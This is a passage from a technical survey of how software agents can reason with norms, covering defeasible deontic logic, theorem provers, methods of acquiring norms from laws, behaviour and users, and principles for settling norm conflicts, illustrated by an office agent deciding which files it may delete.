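The proof now has two stages. First n1 gives +∂O ¬delete, as for any ordinary file. That makes c1 applicable, nothing opposes it, and the theory proves +∂O ¬bin. Exceptions carry over as well. For a temporary file the theory doesn't prove O(¬delete), the reasoner discards c1, and the agent may bin the file without anybody having written a separate exception for bins. (Formally c1 belongs in R_O, although its job is to define a term.)

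A norm base needs a surprising number of such rules. The Pac-Man program had to obey one norm, not to eat ghosts, and it could only move in four directions or stop. Moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is in its edible state and within one step of the cell to the north, and each of the other moves needs its own version of this rule. The program therefore generates the rules again at every step and keeps only those that fit the current positions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* gives the example of a car that must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. To treat the permission as an exception, the car needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding. It also needs rules for "safe", possibly many, such as one that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

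### Writing and computing a strong permission

So far, the theory proves only that deleting the temporary file is not forbidden, which is a weak permission. Governatori and colleagues compute strong permissions with a second tag, +∂P q. Proving +∂P q requires an applicable permissive rule for q, and every obligation rule against q must be inapplicable or lose to a stronger applicable rule. The permissive rule may be a defeater like n2 or a rule with its own arrow, ⇒P, and the two behave almost identically.

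The temporary file fails this test. n2 applies, but so does n1, and nothing outranks n1. The defeater blocks the prohibition, and the prohibition blocks the permission. The author has to add n2 > n1 to get +∂P delete. Neufeld and colleagues use "strongly permitted" more loosely, applying it to an act as soon as a defeater blocks the prohibition, so anyone who combines the two papers should decide which meaning they intend.

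The difference matters when a permission triggers another rule. Suppose the office adds that if the agent may delete a file, it must list the file in a weekly notice. A rule with P(delete) as its condition fires only if the theory proves the permission. Without n2 > n1, the agent would delete temporary files without listing them. Governatori and colleagues say that a rule writer who wants to avoid this can let weak permissions trigger such rules too.

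It matters even more when the norm base grows. Say the office later forbids deleting a file that is open in a running program:

```
n6:  open  ⇒O  ¬delete
```

The author forgets to rank the new norm n6 against n2, an older exception. For an open temporary file, n2 conflicts with n6 and no rule overrides n2, so the theory cannot prove the prohibition. An agent with permissive closure, which deletes whatever it can't prove forbidden, will delete the file. An agent that requires a proof of +∂P delete will leave it alone, because no rule overrides n6. The second test is better for irreversible acts, since a forgotten priority then wastes only some disk space.

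That test should accept a proved obligation as well as a proved permission. In this logic, an obligation to do something implies weak but not strong permission to do it, so an agent that required +∂P before every deletion would refuse to delete its own expired personal data, even though n4 requires it to.

Statutes fit this format quite well. Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act forbids credit activities, with an exception for licence holders. Governatori and colleagues write this as an unconditional prohibition and a stronger rule that permits the activities if the agent has a licence. They also rank permissions with the sign ⊙. Under `space_needed ⇒P delete ⊙ compress`, the agent may delete the file, and if a prohibition defeats that permission, it may compress the file instead. The main reason for having a separate arrow for permissions is that defeaters can't express such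 sequences.

### Linear time and SPINdle

Maher proved in 2001 that a program can compute every conclusion of a propositional defeasible theory in time proportional to the theory's size, and Governatori and colleagues proved the same for the version with obligations and permissions. They measure size by counting the rules and every occurrence of a literal, which is an elementary statement or its negation.

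The algorithm deletes conditions that are known to hold and rules whose conditions have failed. For the temporary file, it deletes `colleagues` from the conditions of n1 and `temporary` from those of n2, because both are facts, and it deletes n3 and n4 because their conditions have failed. Rules n1 and n2 then have no conditions left, and since n1 does not outrank n2, the algorithm records that the prohibition is refuted. Each step permanently removes symbols, so the total work is at most a fixed multiple of the initial number of symbols. The 600,000 instances of n1 to n3 on the office disk have two literals each, which gives a size of 1.8 million, counting both rules and literals. Twice as many files would take about twice as long.

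Default logic can't match this speed even when its language is restricted to a similar level. Maher cites a result that sceptical reasoning remains co-NP-hard when the facts are literals and the defaults have a very simple form, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Defeasible logic is faster because it never explores alternatives. It withholds the conclusion where default logic would branch into several extensions.

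The standard theorem prover is SPINdle, an open-source Java program that takes a theory and returns each literal with its tags. Lam and Governatori report in *The making of SPINdle* that it can handle theories with more than a million rules. Cristani and colleagues timed it on an ordinary desktop computer, using random theories without deontic operators. With 10,000 rules of eight conditions each, SPINdle took 0.43 seconds on average, including 0.08 seconds of reasoning; most of the rest was loading. With forty conditions per rule, the total rose to 1.17 seconds. Their own program, Houdini, was about two to three times as fast overall but used more memory, and its first version did not support obligations or permissions. An office norm base would be far smaller than 10,000 rules, and an agent could keep it loaded, so speed is not a serious obstacle.

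A second route is to write the logic as an answer set meta-program, as Governatori (2024) did in *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic*. The program treats the norms as data and the proof conditions as its own rules. Waldner and colleagues used this implementation for their robot arm and measured 16.6 milliseconds per deontic decision, while the motion planner took 12.5 seconds per action.

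A theory whose rules form a loop can leave a question unanswered. Suppose two departments write that a ban on archiving implies a ban on moving, and vice versa. To refute either ban, the reasoner must first refute the other. The logic does not detect loops, so it proves neither +∂O nor −∂O. Software that reads a missing answer as "not forbidden" would then permit an action because of a drafting mistake. When the prover's conclusions are incomplete, the supervisor that Neufeld and colleagues built returns no compliant actions and falls back on choosing the least bad action.

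### What the rule writer still has to supply

The language is propositional, so it has no variables, and n1 is a template that software has to fill in for each file. This takes little computation for a rule about one file. But a rule against deleting a file that another file links to involves two files, and 200,000 files make 40 billion pairs. In *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning*, Maher, Tachmazidis and colleagues (2020) studied a variant of the logic designed for large-scale computing and found linear complexity for propositional theories but exponential complexity for arbitrary ones. In practice, most files have few links, so a program can avoid most of the pairs by generating only the instances whose conditions hold, as the Pac-Man program does.

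The lack of "or" is harder to work around. Default logic could derive a duty to anonymise from n1 and the amended n4, but a defeasible rule can't have "delete or anonymise" as its conclusion. The author could invent a term, `dispose`, and make it obligatory, but the theory would not work out that anonymising is the only lawful way to dispose of the file. Somebody has to write that inference as a further rule:

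```
O(dispose), O(¬delete)  ⇒O  anonymise
```

Somebody also has to write the priorities. Only rules with opposite conclusions compete, so a norm base with forty prohibitions on deletion and ten exceptions needs at most 400 decisions, however many norms it contains about other things. That is still a lot, and n6 shows the effect of omitting one. Yu and Lu (2024), in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, attach each norm to a legal or ethical principle and rank the principles. Their system also has variables and "or", which adds complexity. An office could adopt only the ranking of principles, but it would still have to decide which norm takes priority when two norms under the same principle conflict.

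Theories are weakest at handling time, because each describes a single moment. A theory has no dates, so other software must compare today's date with the retention date and supply `expired` as a fact. It has no deadlines either, so n5 can require the agent to restore a wrongly deleted file but can't require it to do so within the hour. Cristani and colleagues still planned to add dates, durations and amounts, among other things. For the office this is mostly a nuisance, because ordinary code can compare dates, but each such calculation moves part of a norm's meaning out of the rules that an auditor can read.

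### Choosing a formalism

In David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre's input/output logic, a norm is a pair (*a*, *b*) of propositional formulas, meaning that if *a* is the case, then *b* ought to be. The inputs are facts and the outputs are obligations. In the basic systems, an input is not automatically an output, so they avoid the problem of facts turning into obligations in Horty's early account.

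Its most distinctive contribution is what Governatori and colleagues call dynamic permission. An act is dynamically permitted if nobody could forbid it without also forbidding something that the norms expressly allow. Suppose the office allows the agent to delete temporary files and requires every deletion to be logged. If someone proposed a ban on logging the deletion of temporary files, the ban and the logging duty would together imply that the agent must not delete those files, which contradicts the permission. Logging these deletions is therefore dynamically permitted, and the drafter learns of the conflict before the ban takes effect.

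| | What norms can contain | Worst-case cost | A colleague's file of expired data (n1 against n4) | What an auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default logic | Any logical formula | Π₂ᵖ-complete for sceptical conclusions | Two extensions | Sets of conclusions, with proofs only from an added calculus |
| Answer set programming | Rules with variables, "or" and weights | NP-complete to find an answer set, without variables or "or" | Two best answer sets, or one if the weights differ | An answer set, and a justification from some solvers |
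| Input/output logic | Any propositional formula on either side | At least that of classical propositional proof | Both obligations, and so every obligation, unless extra constraints select consistent sets of norms | The pairs that produced the obligation |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Literals, without "or" | Linear | Neither obligation | The supporting rule, the objections and what answered them |

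Default logic suits a small norm base with complicated contents, when a person wants to see every coherent way of reading the norms together. Input/output logic suits the drafting stage, when a person wants to know how a proposed norm would affect the existing ones. Answer set programming is the best choice when the agent has to pick a whole set of actions at once, such as which files to delete to reach exactly 50 GB with the fewest violations. It is also becoming easier to use for norms because Cabalar and Moar's deolingo adds deontic operators to it and distinguishes explicit from implicit permissions.

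Defeasible deontic logic suits checking each action before an agent takes it. The agent may run this check thousands of times a day, and somebody may later have to defend it. Batsakis, Baryannis and colleagues, in *Legal Representation and Reasoning in Practice*, tested the logic alongside answer sets and formal argumentation on three legal use cases. Cristani and colleagues cite that comparison among the experiments in which SPINdle outperformed some rival implementations. Its explanations are the most useful of the four for an office, because a lawyer can check a record such as "n1 forbade it, n2 conflicted with n1, n3 overrode n2" without learning the logic.

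Such a record is only as reliable as the facts in it. Waldner and colleagues logged the rule, the facts and the verdict for every decision, then compared the log with the true state of the simulation. For their most law-abiding agent, excluding one with perfect perception, a duty to leave the forbidden cell arose 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the object was not in that cell. The duty followed correctly from a wrong position, and the log allowed them to distinguish such errors in the facts from errors in the reasoning.

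## Getting the norms: hand-coding, translated texts and learning from examples

The logics described so far all start from norms that somebody has already written. The five norms in the office example took a few minutes to write, but an agent in daily use might need hundreds, along with the constitutive norms and priorities needed to apply them. People can write these by hand, software can translate them from laws and policies or infer them from what people do, and users can state them while the agent works. These methods differ in how much work they take, how accurate they are and, more importantly, which norms they can capture at all.

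### Writing norms by hand

The largest attempt to write common sense as rules is Cyc. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas and later ran it through his own company, Cycorp. Its staff entered assertions by hand, for example that people stop buying things after they die. Most assertions hold only by default, and when there are arguments both for and against a conclusion, the program compares them. Cyc also sorts assertions into contexts, so what is true in a vampire novel doesn't affect conclusions about an office.

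In 1986 Lenat expected Cyc to need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. In a 2025 history of Cyc, Yuxi Liu put the eventual total at 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and concluded that the project had failed. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos had already called it a catastrophic failure, partly because it never learned to extend itself. Lenat disagreed. In a 2023 paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, he argued that language models lacked Cyc's explicit knowledge and traceable reasoning, and proposed combining the two approaches.

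The critics are right about how much work hand-coding takes, but Cyc is an imperfect guide to how much work background norms would take. Lenat wanted Cyc to have the general knowledge that people need to understand an encyclopaedia, and most of that knowledge describes how the world works. An office agent needs norms for a limited set of actions, though it would still need some of the same knowledge to apply them well, such as the fact that a thesis takes years to write.

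Traffic law is more manageable because much of it already consists of rules with exceptions. Hanif Bhuiyan, Guido Governatori and colleagues encoded Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic so that software could check an automated vehicle's driving against them. Other groups have used temporal logics, which can describe sequences of events. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such encoding of German motorway rules. Its makers extracted the rules, made the wording concrete, defined the terms and then wrote formulas.

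Making the wording concrete can take a lot of judgement. Suppose a traffic code bans crossing a solid white line but lets drivers cross it to get past an obstruction. The ban is one rule and the exception is a defeater. But somebody has to decide whether a parked van or a slow cyclist counts as an obstruction, and each decision becomes another constitutive norm.

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) write in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages of law a day, with a serious risk of burnout. Their evidence is largely anecdotal, though they also cite an experiment that found a similar rate. At that speed, 80 pages of workplace policy would take 16 to 20 working days.

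Accuracy is harder to measure, because researchers normally use a hand-written encoding as the standard for judging other methods. One check is whether experts agree. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders encoded the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act in defeasible deontic logic. When they worked separately, only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After they settled on a shared vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. These figures may exaggerate the problem, since two encodings can differ rule by rule and still give the same verdict in most cases, but an office that hires one coder still gets that coder's reading of its norms.

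Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2025), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, treat differences in interpretation as unavoidable. In their method, a legal expert sorts a text into actors, actions and duties, and a software expert turns the result into executable code. They also want systems to detect and respond to violations, since no design can prevent every violation of a norm that people interpret differently.

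### Translating statutes and policies

Language models can produce a first draft much faster. In *PolicyKG*, Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026) processed 81 pages of policy from the Asian Institute of Technology in 35 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Their system used Mistral 7B, a small open model, and found 443 rules in 1,663 sentences. The system labels each rule as an obligation, permission or prohibition, writes it as a logical formula and converts the formula into a check that other software can run on the university's records.

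The system's labels matched human labels for 86.9% of the rules, and it turned 79.2% of the rules into well-formed formulas. Most of the rules that it didn't came from long or awkwardly formatted sentences, which the system tried to convert directly into checks. Kaewsawee and colleagues also ran the checks for 69 rules on example records, and the system scored 0.866 on a 0-to-1 measure that combines precision and recall.

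The model had the most trouble with permissions, recognising 49 of 75 and labelling 22 of the others as obligations. In the office, that mistake would turn n2 into a duty. The model did far worse on 200 lease clauses, where it recognised almost no permissions. Leases often say that a tenant "shall be entitled to" something, and the model treated "shall" as marking an obligation. PolicyKG also recorded 12 cases of one rule overriding another, but it leaves reasoning about them to other software.

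Horner and colleagues tested translation into defeasible deontic logic itself. They gave several language models 22 passages on complaints from Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code, for which experts had written 52 rules. A version of GPT-4o with extra training on other parts of the code produced 45 rules, 36 of which fully matched one of the experts' 52. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because it also penalises a model for splitting one expert rule into several correct ones or for finding a duty that the experts left out.

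One of the errors would be especially dangerous in an agent. Under the code, a supplier may close a complaint only if the customer consents or if the supplier has complied with one of three other clauses. One output contained the four permissions but not the prohibition they were exceptions to. In simplified form:

```
complaint, consent          ⇒P   close
complaint, clause_complied  ⇒P   close    (one rule for each clause)
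complaint                   ⇒O  ¬close    (missing)
```

An agent with permissive closure could then close any complaint. It would be like giving the office agent n2 without n1.

The models also used up to 96 terms where the experts used 69, including several versions of "resolvable within 15 days". Rules that use different names for the same act never conflict, so a ban on `delete` would not stop an agent from using `remove`. Horner and colleagues left out the superiority relation because the passages rarely needed it, but the office needs it because n3 has to override n2.

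Zin and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by making the model fill in the background before it writes any logic. They used 20 rules from German court decisions about solid white lines. They first asked GPT-4.1 who is doing what and under which conditions, then had it describe the scene, and finally had it write the rule in Prolog, a logic programming language. For a ban on overtaking in the oncoming lane, the model added that a solid line separates opposing traffic and that using the oncoming lane means entering it. The method got 15 rules right, against 12 for a prompt with worked examples and 11 when the input was in a more controlled form of English. The difference is only three or four rules, but the approach seems sensible. It supplies unstated facts and definitions, though not unstated norms.

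Automatic checking can miss serious errors in translated rules. Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, had one AI agent draft rules from the EU's data protection law and four others check them. Human reviewers selected 120 apparently clear cases from the 400 that passed and still found serious errors, although Nguyen and colleagues give no overall error rate. The faulty rules tended to permit too much. In one case, an outside health provider could lawfully process factory workers' medical data. The generated rule extended this exception to the whole programme, so the employer's HR department could also keep and use detailed health data, including anxiety scores. An agent following such a rule could do harm, whereas an agent missing the exception would be too cautious.

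Some of these models are old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 improved from 96.6% to 100% on one set of insurance cases within a month, with no announced change of version. Simpson, Kozak and Doake work for Aethis, a company whose system uses language models to write the rules once and a solver to apply them, so that verdicts don't change with the model. The solver agreed with all 225 of their test cases, but they acknowledge that this follows from running the authored rules deterministically, and it doesn't show that the rules capture the law.

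Even a perfect translator would miss norms that the documents leave out, and these are most likely to be the ones people take most for granted. The office's legal department has probably written down n3, and its retention schedule should contain n4, but a rule against deleting a colleague's thesis to make room is much less likely to be in any handbook. Written codes do contain some obvious norms (the Asian Institute of Technology forbids students to vandalise library books), but organisations have little reason to write down a prohibition that nobody has broken. Criminal law covers the destruction of other people's property, but it doesn't obviously yield n1, because the company may own the files on its disk.

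### Watching what people do

Behaviour can reveal unwritten norms, and Alcaraz reviews many ways of finding them. Some programs treat an act as a norm once enough people do it, and others look for acts that people punish. Prohibitions that everyone obeys are especially hard to learn by observation, because there are no violations or punishments to see. n1 is probably such a prohibition in most offices.

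Stephen Cranefield and colleagues used Bayesian inference, which compares how likely the observations are if the norm exists and if it doesn't. Suppose staff have had 40 chances to free space by deleting a colleague's file and have never done so. If they would have done it one time in ten without a norm, the probability of their never doing it is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. If the norm would have stopped them every time, the odds that it exists rise by a factor of about 68. But restraint is good evidence of a norm only when people had a reason to do the act. If staff would have deleted a file only one time in a thousand without a norm, the odds rise by just 4%.

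The method of Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, uses a learning agent to find acts that people had a reason to do. Its input is a simulated environment and recordings of expert behaviour, and its output is a set of readable rules. It repeats four steps:

1. A reinforcement learner, which learns by trial and reward, works out the best way to reach its goal.
2. The system finds an action that the learner prefers but the experts never take, and treats it as a violation.
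3. A second program generalises from such actions to a logical rule.
4. The system subtracts a penalty from the learner's reward whenever it breaks the rule.

On the shared disk, deleting the largest files would serve the learner's goal, but the recordings would show that staff leave each other's files alone. The system could generalise from this to n1, even though nobody had ever broken it.

Deane and Ray tested Symplex in a traffic simulation, where it learned to stay on the road and to enter a junction only on a green light. They then added recordings of experts leaving the road to avoid a pothole. Symplex learned that the car must not drive into the pothole, and the car left the road to get round it. Deane and Ray give no accuracy figures and knew both original norms in advance, so the test shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

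Symplex also handles exceptions more crudely than a superiority relation does. Newer rules carry larger penalties, so when two norms conflict, the one learned later prevails. An agent that learned about legal holds in its first week and a housekeeping rule in its second would rank the housekeeping rule higher. Leaving the road also still counts as a violation and incurs a penalty, even when it is the right thing to do. Finally, experts may avoid an action for reasons other than a norm against it. If nobody in the office knows about a useful command, Symplex could learn that using it is forbidden.

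### Learning exceptions from judged cases

ARIA, an algorithm in Alcaraz's thesis, learns from cases that somebody has already decided. Its input is a table that lists the features of each case and the decision. Its output is a graph in which one feature can attack another, or attack the decision itself. For a colleague's files, with the decision "n1 applies", ARIA could represent n1 to n3 as:

```
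held  →  temporary  →  n1 applies
```

To use the graph on a file, ARIA first removes the features the file lacks. It then accepts whatever has no remaining attacker, rejects whatever an accepted feature attacks, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. For an ordinary file, only the decision remains, so n1 applies. If the file is temporary, `temporary` defeats the decision, so n1 does not apply. If the file is also under legal hold, `held` defeats `temporary`, and n1 applies again.

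ARIA finds the graph by starting with the decision alone and changing one attack at a time. It ranks graphs higher when they get fewer training cases wrong, and breaks ties by choosing the graph with fewer attacks. This favours short explanations that a person can check.

Alcaraz tested the algorithm, ARIA, on cases it had not seen during training. Its accuracy averaged 91.5% on six standard datasets about subjects such as congressional votes, medical diagnoses and types of wine, none of which concern norms. A standard classifier, the support vector machine, averaged 89.5%, but only because it did badly on one heart-disease dataset. On the other five, it averaged about two points more than ARIA. The more relevant test used 200 cases from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom an autonomous car should spare in an accident. ARIA reached 98.4%, with only five features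 per case. In one example, the result from its graph was to spare two people crossing legally rather than five crossing illegally, and its explanation listed the legal crossing and the equal number of children on each side.

The graph can contain only features that appear in the table, and learning a rare exception takes many cases. Suppose one temporary file in 500 is under legal hold. A random sample of 200 temporary files then has about a two-in-three chance of containing no held file, and without one ARIA cannot learn n3. An office could reduce this risk by adding unusual files to the sample, but it would have to know which features matter.

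### Being told

Users can also state norms as they go. Olson and colleagues, who tested their agent in dialogue, store each norm with a context, a behaviour and a status. A colleague's instructions in the office could become:

| Instruction | Context | Behaviour | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't delete my files" | The speaker owns the file | Deleting the file | Forbidden |
| "You can clear out my temporary ones" | The speaker owns the file, and it is temporary | Deleting the file | Permitted |

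To produce the first row, the software has to connect "my" with the speaker, match "delete" to a term it already uses and read "don't" as a prohibition. For the second row, it also has to work out that "ones" means files and "clear out" means delete. The agent keeps both norms, so it needs a way to settle the conflict between them. Olson and colleagues use a conflict calculus for this.

This takes the user only a sentence per norm, and the agent can ask about anything unclear. But the speaker may not have the authority to decide. For example, a colleague who says "delete all my files" cannot lift a legal hold. A colleague may also not think to state n1 until the agent has deleted something important.

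Each method covers some of the gaps in the others:

| Method | Norms it can reach | Norms it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coding | n1 to n5, if the author thinks of them | Exceptions and priorities that the author doesn't foresee |
| Translating documents | n3 and n4, and n5 if the office has a written procedure for mistakes | n1, because people take it for granted; n2, if the model mistakes it for a duty |
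| Watching behaviour, as in Symplex | n1, and n3 if the recordings show which files are under hold | n2 as an express permission; n5, if the experts never delete a file wrongly |
| Learning from judged cases, as in ARIA | n2 and n3, as exceptions to a known n1 | n4 and n5, unless somebody labels cases for them separately; any exception missing from the sample |
| Being told by users | Any of the five, once somebody with authority states it | n1, until something goes wrong; n3, if the user doesn't know about the hold |

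## Settling conflicts between norms and saying what follows a violation

Norms taken from a retention schedule, a colleague's instructions and recordings of staff have different authors, and some will conflict. The agent will also break some norms, either by mistake or because every available act breaks one. The norm base then has to specify what the agent must do next.

### How a conflict becomes permission

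Both n1 and n4 apply to a colleague's file of expired personal data. Nobody has ranked the two norms, so defeasible deontic logic proves neither obligation, and deleting the file is weakly permitted.

Weak permission, as Governatori and colleagues define it, applies both to acts that no norm covers and to acts on which two norms cancel out. An agent with permissive closure may therefore either delete the file or keep it. In practice it will delete the file, because its task is to free space.

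Oddly, adding a demand to make a norm base stricter can instead make it more permissive. With n1 alone, the agent has to keep the file, but once the office adds n4, the agent may choose whether to keep it.

A simple safeguard is for the software to check whether any applicable rule concerned the act before it applies the closure assumption. If none did, it applies the assumption. If there were rules on both sides and neither side overrode the other, the agent should leave the file alone and ask somebody. But thirty such files a day would mean thirty questions, so the office will also want a way to rank its norms.

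### Four principles for ranking norms

There are four common principles:

- Specificity: the norm with the narrower condition prevails.
- Recency: the later norm prevails.
- Authority: the norm from the higher authority prevails.
- Stated priority: somebody has written down which norm prevails, as with n3 > n2.

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) cites the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin for the view that if a higher authority permits an act, a lower authority can no longer prohibit it.

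Specificity is of limited use for ranking these norms. On the usual definition, one norm is more specific than another if its condition implies the other's but not the reverse. By this definition, n2 is not more specific than n1, because a temporary file need not belong to a colleague. For n2 to be more specific, its condition would have to be written as `colleagues, temporary`. Specificity does not rank n1 and n4 either, because many colleagues' files are not expired and many expired files belong to nobody in particular.

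The principles can also disagree. Here are two cases about temporary files in a project folder:

| What people have told the agent | Specificity | Recency | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| In January the legal department bans deleting anything in the folder. In March the team leader allows the agent to delete its temporary files. | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| In January the team leader allows the agent to delete the temporary files. In March the same team leader bans deleting anything in the folder. | Allowed | Forbidden | No answer |

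The legal department's January ban should prevail because the department has more authority. If the more specific norm always won, anybody could undo a legal hold by granting a sufficiently narrow permission. The team leader's change of mind is harder to settle. A traditional legal maxim favours the earlier, specific norm, assuming that people who make general rules don't mean to cancel every exception. That assumption is reasonable for a legislature, but a team leader who says "don't delete anything in there" may have just discovered that one of the temporary files matters. An agent that can't ask should follow the ban, because keeping a useless file does very little harm.

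### A calculus for norms stated in conversation

Olson and colleagues reach the same verdict about the team leader with a calculus that combines recency and breadth. They designed it for a user who keeps revising earlier instructions and never states any priorities. It uses a classification of conflicts from the legal philosopher Alf Ross. Two norms conflict if one forbids what the other allows or requires and both apply in the same situation. The type of conflict depends on how the acts they cover are related:

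| Conflict | Relation between the acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | They are the same | "Don't delete my drafts" and "You may delete my drafts" |
| Indirect | One norm's acts are a part of the other's | "Don't delete my files" and "You may delete my drafts" |
| Intersecting | They overlap, but neither contains the other | "You may delete my drafts" and "Don't delete anything that clients have seen" |

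The agent first picks a plan and then checks whether the norms permit it, so the calculus treats "you must" as "you may". Norm n4 would never cause the agent to delete expired data. It would only allow a deletion the agent already had some other reason to make.

Under prohibitive closure, the agent may perform an act only if a stated permission covers it and no prohibition defeats that permission. A prohibition that applies to the act defeats the permission in either of two situations:

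- The user stated the prohibition later, and it covers everything that the permission covers.
- The prohibition does not cover everything that the permission covers. In this case the order doesn't matter.

A permission therefore overrides a prohibition only if the prohibition came earlier and is at least as broad. If a colleague says "don't delete my files" and then "you may delete my drafts", the agent may delete the drafts. If the order is reversed, it may not. A narrower prohibition always limits a broader permission, and where the two only partly overlap, the prohibition takes precedence.

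Under permissive closure, an act is forbidden if a stated prohibition covers it and no permission defeats the prohibition. A permission can defeat a prohibition only if it is later and no broader. Olson and colleagues' wording of this rule omits a necessary condition, that the permission must cover the act in question. Without this condition, permission to delete drafts would lift the ban on deleting everything else. Once the condition is added, the two closure assumptions differ only for acts the user has not mentioned.

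In the calculus, n1 bans deleting a colleague's file and n4 requires deleting expired data. These acts overlap, so the ban takes precedence and the agent keeps the file. The conflict cannot make the deletion permissible. But the agent has left n4 unfulfilled and has no reason to tell anybody.

The results also depend on how the software records each norm, because the calculus compares how broad the acts are and ignores how broad the contexts are. Suppose a colleague says "don't delete my thesis" and a month later "you may delete my files". If the software records the forbidden act as "deleting the thesis", the ban is narrower than the permission and still applies. If it records the act as "deleting a file" and the context as "the file is the thesis", both norms concern the same act, so the later one overrides the ban and the agent may delete the thesis. Both ways of recording the sentence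 look natural, so software that uses this calculus should put such details into the act.

Olson and colleagues tested the calculus with SocialBot, an agent that people talk to in Microsoft Teams. Users tell SocialBot what they like and who it may tell, and other users then ask about them. SocialBot works under prohibitive closure. Olson and colleagues generated 1,536 dialogues covering the possible combinations of conflicts, preferences, norms and questions, and wrote the correct answers by hand. In one dialogue, a user called Plato forbids SocialBot to discuss his taste in drinks with Socrates, then allows it to share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot should refuse to say, because telling Socrates about the juice falls under both the ban and the permission.

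SocialBot answered all 1,536 questions correctly, which is good evidence that the program interprets these sentences and applies the rules as intended. But Olson and colleagues wrote both the dialogues and the answers, so the result doesn't show much about whether the rules match what people mean. For example, a real person in Plato's position might have meant that it was now fine to mention juice, even to Socrates.

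The test also covered only one type of action, sharing preferences. The calculus handles only one user's norms at a time, so it cannot weigh a colleague's permission against a hold from the legal department.

### Arguments among stakeholders

In *Building Jiminy Cricket* (2018), Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre designed an architecture for norms from several parties. It takes its name from Pinocchio's adviser. In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The home can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. Each stakeholder has its own norms:

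- The family wants the home to tell the parents and, once they know, not to tell the police.
- The manufacturer doesn't want the home to report customers unless the law requires it.
- The law requires the home to report illegal behaviour to the police.

The teenager could argue that medical use isn't illegal, but the home has observed that the use is recreational. The software builds arguments from the norms, records which arguments attack which, and looks for the largest consistent sets of arguments that counter every attack on them. There are two such sets, one with the law's argument for calling the police and the other with the family's and the manufacturer's arguments against it.

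The software chooses between the arguments by comparing the values behind them. Liao and colleagues assume a ranking with legality at the top and health at the bottom, and they consider two methods for comparing whole sets of values. Under the "democratic" method, one set is at least as good as another if it can match or beat each of the other's values. The law's set wins because it contains legality. Under the "elitist" method, the two sets tie because both contain health. The choice of method can therefore determine whether the home calls the police, though it is a technical setting the family will probably never see.

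The 2023 version drops the fixed ranking, because the stakeholders may not agree on one. Instead, the software goes through four steps and stops when it has resolved the dilemma:

1. It considers each stakeholder's norms separately and checks whether their recommendations clash.
2. It puts all their arguments together, so that one stakeholder's argument can defeat another's.
3. It combines the norms themselves, so that a single argument can use norms from several stakeholders.
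4. It applies its own rules about which stakeholder is most competent in the situation.

Combining norms can produce duties that no stakeholder's norms produce alone. In a smart speaker example, the manufacturer supplies a constitutive norm that being registered in Norway counts as doing business there legally, and a legal norm requires companies doing business there to comply with the EU's data protection law. The duty to comply follows only from both norms together.

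In the office, the colleague would supply n1 and a data protection officer would supply n4. The fourth step could then let the officer decide about personal data and the colleague decide about everything else in the colleague's files. Under this rule, the agent would delete the expired file. The rule is the authority principle limited by subject, and it fits how offices already divide responsibility.

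Jiminy's final recommendation includes an obligation if it holds in at least one extension, but a permission only if it holds in all of them. This is a sensible precaution against treating a conflict between norms as permission.

Somebody still has to write the rules about competence. In an extended abstract of the 2023 paper, Liao and colleagues call the source of these priorities "domain specific" and assume that the rules are given. The stakeholders also have to foresee the situations that need norms, and if they can, they could perhaps settle the conflicts before deployment. Liao and colleagues reply that stakeholders can change during an agent's lifetime, and that keeping their norms separate shows who supported each decision.

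### Choosing the least serious violation

Sometimes ranking stakeholders doesn't help, because every option violates some norm. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, give each norm a positive whole-number weight. The agent picks the decision whose violated norms have the lowest total weight. Their logic allows an act to be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction, so it can represent n1 and n4 together.

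Suppose a self-driving car must move right when an emergency vehicle approaches from behind (weight 1) but must not move right if there is a cyclist there (weight 2). An emergency vehicle is approaching:

| Decision | Cost if there is no cyclist | Cost if there is a cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 |

If the car doesn't know whether there is a cyclist, it assumes the worst case for each option. Moving right could bring a penalty of 2 and staying brings a penalty of 1, so it stays. This may turn out to be the wrong choice, since moving right would have brought no penalty if the road was clear.

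The designer can avoid this mismatch by writing the norms in terms of what the car believes. The car must move right if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and must not move right if it can't rule one out. These two norms never apply together, so the designer doesn't need to rank them. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that if the norms depend only on the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs are true, the decision the agent judges best is in fact the best. An existing type of solver can find the best decision under such norms, but Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the method.

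The worst-case rule would be useful on the shared disk. Suppose n3 has weight 5 and n4 has weight 1. If the agent hasn't checked whether an expired file is under legal hold, deleting it could violate n3, while keeping it violates only n4, so the agent keeps it. But the rule ignores probabilities. The agent keeps the file whether the chance of a hold is one in two or one in a million, so it might delete nothing until it has ruled out every hold.

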